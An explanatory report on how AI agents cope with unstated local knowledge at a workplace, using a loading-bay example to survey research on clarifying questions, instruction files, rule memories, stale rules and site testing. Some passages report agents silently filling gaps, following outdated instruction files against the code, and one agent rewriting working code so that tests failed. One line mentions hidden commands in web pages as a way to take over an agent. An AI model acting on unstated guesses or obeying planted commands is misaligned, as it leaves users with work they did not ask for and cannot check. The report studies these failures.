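Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results show that the same model could ask readily in one kind of work and hardly at all in another. Asking helped a great deal on the tool-using tasks, though it didn't bring the models back to the 87 to 100 per cent they had completed on the original versions. GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on these tasks, and a language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions.

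Agents also changed how many questions they asked depending on what they were told about the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also made less progress on the tasks with the executive. An agent told not to bother the early shift may likewise ask fewer questions and get less done.

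This test is easier than a real site in two ways. The simulated user always had the missing information, whereas a worker may be busy or not know. Pu and colleagues also filtered out cases where removing a detail left a different but valid task, such as when a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users. That made sense for their purpose, but omitting a local constraint often has this effect. An instruction to use the nearest free bay is complete and correct for a warehouse whose gates all work, so its wording gives the agent no reason to ask whether one is broken.

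Other studies suggest that agents tend to fill gaps in their instructions without mentioning them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to three research agents that search for documents and write long reports. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing. Their searches used fewer of the user's words and more terms that came from neither the question nor the documents, which suggests that the agents were drawing on their training. The reports met the user's needs less well, but their citations were as accurate as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

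Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, their reports lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues think the gaps that agents notice may be the larger ones, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. A packer can at least correct a stated assumption if she sees it in time.

Sometimes a model can recognise a gap but doesn't act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. Given only the question, however, they nearly always answered it, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Adding relevant documents improved the answers but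 made the models even less likely to ask. If agents behave in the same way, giving one a long site manual could make it less likely to ask about whatever the manual leaves out.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about an ambiguous reference and usually acted on a guess, while language models sometimes did ask. Guessing is reasonable when a partner is watching and can correct a mistake at once, but the packer learns of the agent's guess only when the lorry is at the gate.

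### What prompts and training can change

Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions can greatly improve its results when a user leaves out requirements. In *τ-Rec-Books*, Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026) had four agents recommend books to a simulated reader, and varied only when the reader revealed the requirements. The agents succeeded in 97.5 per cent of cases when the reader stated everything at the start, and in 75.6 per cent when they had to ask for some of it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user might have unstated requirements and that the agent should ask about them, every agent succeeded at least 93.1 per cent of the time. The sentence may have worked by raising the agents' estimate of p in the calculation above.

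The test made asking unusually easy, since there was no penalty for questions and one question naming every field would get everything the reader was willing to say. A general instruction to ask can fail in harder settings. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

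In a third version of the book test, the reader never stated some requirements and only accepted or rejected the books that the agent proposed. Success fell to 28.3 per cent. The reader resembled a packer whose tacit knowledge lets her reject a loading plan but not explain why. Most failures happened because the agent recommended a book that it had never proposed to the reader. Yet a simple program that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 129 of the 135 tasks that had an answer. Narasimhan and Narasimhan also told the agents to propose a book first, but the agents still did no better than a program that worked through the most popular titles. So an agent that shows its plan to the packer also has to work out what her rejection rules out.

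Training can teach a model to be more selective. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) traces part of the problem to models learning mainly to answer questions, with little practice in judging when to ask one. Li and colleagues reward a model for two things:

1. A useful question. The reward is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when the user's reply is included, log p(answer | reply) − log p(answer | no reply).
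2. Asking at the right time. The model gains or loses reward depending on whether the request really was ambiguous.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about incomplete software tasks, favouring questions that affect the result and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8 per cent while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The user's ability to answer is just as important at a loading bay, where a packer can say whether a gate sticks in the rain but probably not what load its motor can take.

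These methods need examples in which somebody already knows what was missing. Training on thousands of them can teach a model what incomplete requests usually look like and which questions tend to help, but not how often the gate of bay 2 sticks. Agents may also respond more to visible difficulty than to local risk. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, the company's coding agent stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Assigning a lorry to one of two bays looks easy, so an agent that asks mainly when work looks hard would probably not ask about it.

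### Deciding what a rule means in a new case

An agent that learns a local fact in time may still have to decide what its instructions mean given that fact. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) compares algorithms with police officers, judges and other officials who apply general policy to individual people. When an official meets an unforeseen case, she can work out what the rule ought to mean and decide accordingly. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and its designers can correct that boundary only after somebody notices a bad decision, which is too late to help the first person affected. One of the paper's examples is YouTube's software, which misclassified video essays about gender and sexuality as obscene.

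This contrast is weaker for language models than for the classifiers of 2019. If a driver reports that water is standing in the gate track, an agent can infer, without retraining, that "nearest free bay" means the nearest bay a lorry can use, and send the lorry to bay 1. But it can reinterpret the rule only if something alerts it that the case is unusual, and without the driver's report it can't tell a wet morning from any other.

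Officials also use discretion badly, like the bail judges who gave weight to race and to unrelated violent cases. An agent that freely reinterprets its rules would be easy to manipulate, since anyone who wanted an exception could invent a local fact. One way to limit this is to let the agent decide for itself to be more cautious, but require a person's approval before it relaxes a rule. It could then keep a lorry away from bay 2 because of a driver's message, but if a supplier said that the plant always skips the compliance review for a medical device, the agent would need approval to skip it. Caution can also cause problems, though. If the only other bay is reserved for medicines at six o'clock, keeping the lorry out of bay 2 may delay them, so the agent should ask the shift lead.

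## Turning workers' knowledge into something an agent can use

An agent that asks about the gate at bay 2 once and keeps the answer can avoid a winter of delays. But somebody has to supply the answer in a form the agent can use. Workers can write down what they know, or a language model can interview them or try to infer their knowledge from past decisions. A company can collect rules from all these sources in a shared memory.

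### Instruction files

The simplest method is to write the facts in a file that the agent reads before it starts work. Software developers do this for coding agents, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file might give the command for running the project's tests and list the conventions for new code. The best evidence on this method also comes from software, because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the file and test the results.

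Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files with four coding agents on 438 tasks. Files that a language model had written from the project's code made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20 to 23 per cent. Files written by developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised success by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. They still did significantly better than the model-written files (p = 0.038). A likely reason is that the agent can find most of what a model writes by reading the code itself, whereas a developer can add things the code doesn't show.

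The agents did follow specific instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. General overviews of the project did not help them find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only specific requirements that the project's other documents leave out.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) studied why the files make so little difference, using 288 runs of two agents on 17 tasks. Success rates were about the same with and without the files. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents had made engineering mistakes that no extra fact would have prevented. For example, one agent wrote code that retried after a login expired, but the task called for renewing the login before it expired.

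One local fact may have changed how an agent worked. The file for one project warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. The experiment was small, though, and the difference could be chance. Khatri calculated that the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect on success more than 40 per cent of the time.

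Both studies probably understate how useful a file would be in a warehouse, because a coding agent can often find the same facts in the code. But a warehouse has a harder problem before the agent even reads the file, because the person writing it may not think to mention the gate.

### Interviews by a language model

An interviewer can ask about things that a worker would leave out of a written account. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, designed an agent that interviews employees one at a time to build a description of a company's data table. After each answer it updates the description, scores it and looks for gaps. It then asks another question or moves on to a colleague. It starts with junior staff to avoid burdening their managers.

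The researchers ran 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, played both the interviewer and the employees. One employee knew everything about the table, and parts of this knowledge spread through the company much as a disease does.

Zuin and colleagues report that the agent recovered the full knowledge in 94.9 per cent of runs. This means only that its final description mentioned every column of the table, and the agent knew the columns from the start. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals rated them, on average, 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence.

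The agent could produce good descriptions without meeting the one employee who knew everything. In companies of 200, it reached that person in only 14 per cent of runs. But it made an average of about 36 contacts, counting repeat visits, to document a single table. In a real company, those conversations would take up a lot of working time.

The simulated employees also had their facts in writing, no other work to do and no job to lose, and the interviewer had a list of columns to ask about. Nobody has such a list for a loading bay, so an interviewer might ask about door heights and opening hours but not about rain. It might do better to ask about events, such as the last time the packer sent a lorry to a bay other than the planned one, and why. Zuin and colleagues have begun a trial with real employees at Kunumi, the firm where they work, but so far they report only that the documentation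 seems to have improved.

### Inferring rules from past decisions

If people can't explain what they do, a model might work it out from examples. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on tutors who teach mathematics to primary-school children by text message. Each example includes a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o read 320 examples and listed the steps that experts follow. The researchers compared this list with three steps that earlier researchers had identified by interviewing four expert tutors.

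They then gave different guidance to different groups of people who had never tutored mathematics. The final sample had 456 people, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted each novice's score from an expert's score on the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices received | Average gap between expert and novice |
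|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps the model wrote without reading any examples | 0.48 |
| Steps inferred from examples, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps inferred from examples, with no limit on their number | −0.09 |

The unlimited inferred steps scored about half a point higher than the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. About four fifths of the advantage was in caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The second of the eight inferred steps was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies in the inferred-steps group opened with something like "Good try".

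Experts can easily put that advice into words, and those interviewed had done so. Their version listed encouragement as one of about ten possible strategies, while the model's made it a separate step near the top. So the experiment may show that beginners find steps easier to follow than a list of options, whoever writes them. The scoring is a smaller concern. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71), though nobody measured whether the pupils learned more.

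The tutoring data were also unusually clean, because the experts saw the same conversation as the model and no planning software had told them how to reply. Amazon's route records, by contrast, mix drivers' choices with the company's own zone rules. A warehouse's records might show that a lorry went to bay 1 but not that it had rained, so a model would need weather data to find the pattern, as well as enough cases. With only one to three examples, the tutoring steps led GPT-4o to replies that scored below or close to the experts' own.

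### A shared memory of rules

Whichever method produces a rule, the company has to store it where the right agent will find it. Kirchdorfer and colleagues, who described the mismatched invoice, propose a shared memory made of small units. Each unit holds one rule, with its source, the situations it applies to, what to do and why. A unit for the gate might look like this:

- **Applies to:** lorries due at bay 2 on the morning after heavy rain
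- **Action:** use bay 1, or ask the shift lead if bay 1 is taken
- **Purpose:** water collects in the floor track, and the gate sticks

A program compares each new rule with the stored ones and flags duplicates and conflicts. A person who knows the subject then approves, edits or rejects the new rule. When an agent starts a task, another program selects the rules that apply and adds them to the agent's context.

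Kirchdorfer and colleagues tried this on an invented company whose nine documents contained 11 purchasing rules. An agent received ten requests from employees, four times each, and had to make the purchase correctly or refuse it. Without access to the rules, it acted correctly in 30 per cent of runs. Ordinary document search raised that to 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the model, and the memory raised it to 88 or 95 per cent. The search failed on rules that apply to every purchase. When an employee asked for notebooks, for instance, it missed the finance policy that requires a cost centre for all purchases, because that policy doesn't resemble a request for notebooks.

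With the better model, the memory beat search by six runs out of 40, and the team that designed the memory also wrote the test. The researchers did not test giving the agent all nine documents, because a large company has too many for that. A warehouse with three pages of notes could give the agent all of them. Most of the remaining errors were purchases the agent refused but should have made, because the extraction program had stated a rule too broadly. A shift lead could make the same mistake by writing that bay 2 is unusable in rain, when a light shower does no harm.

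*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a larger trial at Yahoo with 87 "skills", packages that combine a procedure with its tools and limits. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal works at Yahoo, and people's estimates of time saved can differ greatly from measured time.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge the methods reach

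Cho and colleagues say their model uncovered tacit knowledge, and Zuin and colleagues say the same of their interviewer. Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective) give a way to check both claims.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks | Kind it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | What a worker thinks of writing | Text the agent reads every time | The writer leaves out the obvious | Relational |
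| Interview | Workers' answers | A description with fewer gaps | Nobody asks the right question | Relational, including facts nobody thought to mention |
| Inference from decisions | Records of what experts did | Steps or rules | The records lack the clue or reflect someone else's instructions | Relational, and habits that experts haven't noticed |
| Shared memory | Rules from any source | The few rules that fit the task | A rule is too broad, or the agent doesn't receive it | Only what another method has already put into words |

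All four methods suit relational knowledge, which people could state but haven't. The simulated employees' facts were relational, since each employee had them as text. The tutors' advice to praise effort was also relational.

None of the studies recovered somatic knowledge, such as how a packer can tell from the drag of a gate whether it will move. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026), a proposal without data, argues that the weak signals experts respond to are often missing from documents and logs. A company could fit a sensor to measure the strain on the gate's motor, but that would replace the packer's feel for the gate without explaining it.

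Knowing how to correct a child kindly is collective knowledge, which people learn largely by living among others. GPT-4o had picked up much of how to do this from its training text, and the steps it wrote without seeing any tutoring examples helped novices about as much as the steps from the expert interviews. The same approach doesn't work for the customs of a twelve-person shift, because no training text describes them.

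### Who does the work of supplying context

When a company doesn't organise any of this, the workers who use the model do it themselves. For *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight Master's students in Paris for seven months while they worked in jobs such as legal intern and research assistant. The researchers collected 600 of the students' conversations with language models and discussed these conversations with the students in regular meetings.

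The students had to break their work into pieces that a model could handle, explain the background, check the output and explain again. One found that setting the context took "a lot of energy and thought". Another found that too much context made the answers worse. The group was most bothered that their corrections did not last. Camille, a legal intern, likened the models to interns who never learn, because they need constant reminders of instructions that a human intern would pick up by watching.

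Eight students at an elite university are a small and unusual sample, and they used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer agents can keep notes between sessions. But the study points to lost time that measures of an agent's success leave out. If ten people on a shift each spend five minutes a day telling an agent the same things, the company loses more than four hours of work in a five-day week. Bakal uses the term "institutional knowledge tax" for a similar burden on senior engineers, who have to supply what agents and newcomers can't infer.

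The user's knowledge also seems to affect whether the work succeeds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. A model rated how much the user in each session knew about the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

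Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19 per cent of the time, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. A background in software mattered less, since people with software jobs succeeded in 34 per cent of the sessions that produced code and everyone else in 29 per cent.

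Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and the same estimated value, but the link between expertise and success may still be partly circular. Anthropic had a model rate expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that was going badly could make its user look like a novice. If the result holds, most of the benefit comes from a working knowledge of the subject, and a packer who joined last year might brief an agent nearly as well as someone with twenty years on the site.

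### Reasons to share knowledge and reasons to withhold it

A worker who explains a site to an agent may be helping the company to manage without her. Her notes can also reveal how she spends her day, and she may get neither credit nor pay for them. But she is also one of the people who have to free the gate, which takes two people twenty minutes. If a note that takes five minutes to write prevents that delay even once, it saves her time.

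These motives suggest that workers will readily share facts that save them trouble and hold back knowledge that makes them hard to replace. A packer gives up little by explaining the gate, but a dispatcher whose standing depends on knowing every crew and district has more to lose.

There is little field evidence on how workers weigh these motives when deciding what to tell an AI agent. Alcaras and Ricci note that many workers hide or play down their use of language models, especially where employers discourage it, and several of their participants described censoring themselves at work. This concerns the use of AI rather than facts about a site, but a worker who hides her use of a model can't openly share the instructions that finally made it work.

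Another of their participants, Alice, felt safe asking a chatbot questions that might seem stupid to a colleague, because it wouldn't judge her. Workers might be equally frank with an interviewing agent, but they would probably become more guarded once they realised their manager could read the answers.

Evidence from before language models is mixed on whether workers' reluctance is the main obstacle to sharing what they know. In London, ambulance unions were at first reluctant to let crews help design the dispatch software, and the designers misjudged the crews' habits. However, Bakal cites research by Gabriel Szulanski, who found that poor motivation was not the main obstacle to moving knowledge within a company. The bigger obstacles were recipients who lacked the background to absorb it, uncertainty about why a practice worked, and strained relations between the two sides. But Szulanski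 studied transfers between people, and a colleague who learns a packer's job is less of a threat to her than software that the company can run on every shift.

If workers are reluctant to be interviewed, a company may be tempted to infer rules from its records without asking them. Workers who find out may record less or follow every plan exactly as written, and the records would then contain less of what they know. The company could instead pay workers for the time they spend on notes, credit them by name if they wish, and tell them beforehand who will read the notes and whether jobs depend on the outcome. It could check whether this works by offering credit to some randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many useful facts each shift contributes.

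### Keeping the rules up to date

A stored rule describes the site as it was when someone wrote the rule. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company software projects in which nobody had ever changed 73.8 per cent of the AI configuration files. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by contrast, found that developers actively edit such files. But an edited file can still be out of date, because people rarely delete old instructions, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes. It also cites a check of 356 projects, 23 per cent of which had outdated references in their instruction files.

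Agents tend to follow an instruction file even when they detect that it is wrong. Xu and Wu wrote 40 small programs whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. Two coding agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the program's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

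Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that nobody can take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. When the researchers added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. The code was always right in their test, but in a company that has just adopted a new convention and not yet updated its code, the same sentence would lead the agent to follow the old convention.

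Under the same ranking, an agent at a loading bay may follow a stored rule to avoid bay 2 even when a sensor shows the gate opening normally, because the sensor reading is only tool output.

Outdated rules can also last because agents work around them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real instructions that had become wrong when developers moved code. All three had stayed in place through later edits to their files, 13 edits in one case. Two models attempted 22 repair tasks in 732 runs, with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. The models fixed nearly every bug whichever version of the instruction they had. But one instruction gave an old test command, and with it Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two more steps per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. No agent corrected the file, even though in 19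 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the repair ran no tests.

Mehtiyev and colleagues also found that correcting an instruction worked better than deleting it, because agents sometimes guessed the old location when the instruction was missing. The same probably applies to people. After a fitter replaces the gate's track, the early shift can learn about the repair from a note reading "repaired in May", but not from a warning that has been deleted.

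Even slow change adds up. Suppose each rule in a site memory has a 2 per cent chance of becoming false in any month. If nobody checks, about 22 per cent of the original rules will be wrong after a year (1 − 0.98¹²). If someone checks and corrects them all every three months, the share never rises above about 6 per cent.

Checking every rule takes time, so a company could also tie checks to events. The purpose recorded with each rule can help identify those events. If a rule exists because water gets into a gate's floor track, it needs checking again when someone replaces the track. When the fitter closes the repair order, the maintenance system could send every rule about that gate to the shift lead, who can try the gate after the next heavy rain.

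## Testing whether an agent will work at a particular site

A company can fill a site memory with approved rules and still not know whether the agent will do the job. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. But benchmark briefs normally include everything the agent needs, and the instructions for a real job often leave some of it out.

### How far a benchmark can overstate success

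Let a be the share of jobs an agent completes with full context, b the share it completes without it, and q the share of real jobs that lack it. The success rate at the site is

(1 − q)a + qb.

An agent might succeed on 90 per cent of jobs when it has full context and 20 per cent when it doesn't. At a site where half the jobs lack full context, it would succeed on 55 per cent (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20). That rate would be 83 per cent if one job in ten lacked full context, and 34 per cent if eight in ten did. A benchmark that gives full context for every job would score this agent at 90 per cent.

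Using a model that does better on complete briefs improves success at the site only slightly here. Raising a, the success rate on complete briefs, from 90 to 99 per cent lifts overall success to 59.5 per cent, while raising b, the success rate on incomplete briefs, from 20 to 60 per cent lifts it to 75 per cent. No benchmark can measure q, the share of briefs that are incomplete, because it depends on how much the people at that site leave unsaid.

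### What GDPval puts in the brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote from a price list. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

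Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context in the prompt, although they acknowledge that working out the context of a real task often takes effort. They also left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. Those exclusions probably remove most of the tasks in which local context matters.

In one trial, they cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. This trial was still easier than the loading bay, because the agent could find some of the missing information in the files. The result is evidence that b is lower than a even when an agent can recover the missing information, but the trial didn't test facts that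 no file contains.

The paper's timings show what a low b would cost. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional reviews each attempt and redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough. If w is the share of attempts that are good enough, and the model's own few minutes don't count, the average time is

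109 + 404(1 − w) minutes.

This is less than 404 only if w is above 27 per cent. With the invented success rates, a job with full context takes 149 minutes and a job without it takes 432, which is longer than doing it without the agent. The average across the site is 291 minutes, so the agent still saves time. Staff would save more if they did the jobs without full context themselves, provided they can tell which ones those are. The calculation also leaves out the damage from bad results that go unnoticed. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's failures rated about 3 per cent of them catastrophic, for example because the advice was dangerous.

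### Why the Remote Labor Index gives much lower scores

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. On the GDPval benchmark that autumn, the best model matched or beat the professional on 47.6 per cent of tasks.

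Both benchmarks supply the context for their tasks, so missing context probably doesn't explain the gap. The freelancer who had done each project provided its brief and input files, and reviewers asked for anything that was missing. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that involves talking to the client or working as part of a team.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two and found several other differences.

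| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts devised them | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Video, audio, 3D models and designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | What the task needs, sometimes through web search | What the task needs |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

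The type of output probably explains much of the gap. Models were weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and the agents worked on Linux computers that could not run Photoshop and some other professional programs. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the agents' failures and found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults.

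Task length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the Remote Labor Index, reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) that success on that benchmark did not fall as human working time rose.

The update gives newer scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from a better set-up. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

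GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 per cent on GDPval is harder to update. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, has run newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks. But it compares the models only with one another, so its results don't show how often they match a professional.

A third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's comparison, APEX-Agents, is a little closer to a real office. Agents do legal, consulting and banking tasks in a file system that also contains duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30 per cent. The clutter may have contributed to the low score, but the task writers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. The files always contained the information the agents needed.

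Brand and Burnham point out that a complete brief is fairly realistic for freelance work, because an outside worker starts with little context and the client has to write down what they need to know. So q may be low for a firm that already outsources such work, but it is likely to be higher for work that has always stayed with the early shift, who never needed a brief.

### Developers who knew their own code

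METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI tools on jobs where the worker knew the site very well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

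Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. A company that relies on asking staff whether an agent saves them time could make the same mistake.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including unwritten knowledge of the codebase. One developer said the AI often acted like a newcomer to the project and edited the wrong place. Another kept a line of code because of an odd case involving older data. The developers knew what data the program would handle but found this very hard to explain to the model.

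This evidence comes from what developers reported, and the trial can't show how much of the delay unwritten knowledge caused. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They may also have used AI too much because they overestimated how useful it was. The measured delay did appear to be greater on tasks that developers already knew how to do, which fits the explanation because on those tasks they would have the most to tell the AI and the least to gain from it.

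The slowdown didn't recur in METR's second trial (2026), which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI (from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower), and 47 new recruits finished 4 per cent faster (from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

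Newer tools may have become better at finding a project's unwritten conventions in its code, or they may have saved so much time elsewhere that the missing knowledge mattered less. The second trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows how a test can go wrong when participants choose the cases. A company should therefore test an agent on every job from a chosen period, not on jobs that staff or the agent's supplier pick.

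### Earlier warnings from medicine

Medical AI had similar trouble before general-purpose agents existed. Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. It matched specialists in laboratory tests, with sensitivity and specificity above 90 per cent. Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

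A good photograph requires a dark room, so that the patient's pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 per cent) for low quality. Nurses sometimes thought they could read an image that the system had rejected. The clinics also needed a working internet connection to upload the photographs. One clinic screened about 100 patients instead of 200 on a day when its connection failed for two hours.

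The laboratory result could be accurate for good images and still be of little use for predicting performance in these clinics. Any nurse could have told the developers that the room had no blinds, and a morning's trial in one clinic would have shown it.

Sometimes the answers used to score a system are incomplete. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how experts deal with uncertainty in practice, for example by looking into a patient's history. A tool could therefore agree with the labels and still be of little use to someone making a diagnosis.

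A warehouse that scores an agent against past bay assignments runs the same risk, because the records don't show why the shift crew chose each bay, and some of those choices were probably wrong.

### A site test step by step

A field evaluation tests the agent where it will be used, with the site's own workers, equipment and cases. The steps below combine methods from the studies above. Nobody has yet shown that this sequence predicts success better than a benchmark does.

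1. **Watch the work.** An observer sits with staff for several shifts, including some difficult ones. The observer notes each time somebody departs from the plan, asks a colleague or checks something that isn't on a screen.
2. **Collect exceptions from staff.** The observer asks each worker separately about the last time the obvious plan would have failed. For each exception, the notes should say what causes it, how often it happens and what it costs.
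3. **Build cases from near misses.** A near miss is an occasion when somebody caught a problem in time, such as the morning when the packer redirected a lorry from bay 2. The case contains only what the agent would have had before anyone intervened. If the gate was in nobody's files, it stays out of the case. Each case needs a twin without the problem, such as the same lorry on a dry morning, so that an agent can't pass by always avoiding bay 2.
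4. **Run the agent alongside the workers without letting it act.** The agent receives each live job and records what it would do, but it has no permission to send anything. The company must save the agent's inputs before staff decide, because a booking that already names bay 1 gives away the answer.
5. **Have those workers judge the output.** They see the agent's plan and the shift's plan without labels, and say whether each would have worked on that day.
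6. **Repeat the test when the site changes.** A new gate, supplier, instruction or model version can all change the result. If the fitter repairs the track of bay 2, the old case stays in the set, but sending the lorry there becomes the right answer.

An agent may respond to a test case by asking a question, and it should pass if the question would have brought out the constraint. Someone who knows the site therefore has to be available to answer. That person should answer only what was asked, as a busy packer would.

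The built cases also need to be weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose an agent passes 38 of 40 ordinary cases and 4 of 20 wet-morning cases. Its raw score is 70 per cent, but wet mornings make up a third of the test cases and only a tenth of actual mornings. With weighting, its expected success is 87.5 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20). The company should also look at the 20 per cent success rate on wet-morning cases, because it shows that the packer should keep those jobs.

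### Who should judge the results

Judges disagree more about some kinds of work than others. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, probably because most of the work they judged was clearly unacceptable. At least two workers should therefore judge each plan, and give a reason if they reject it.

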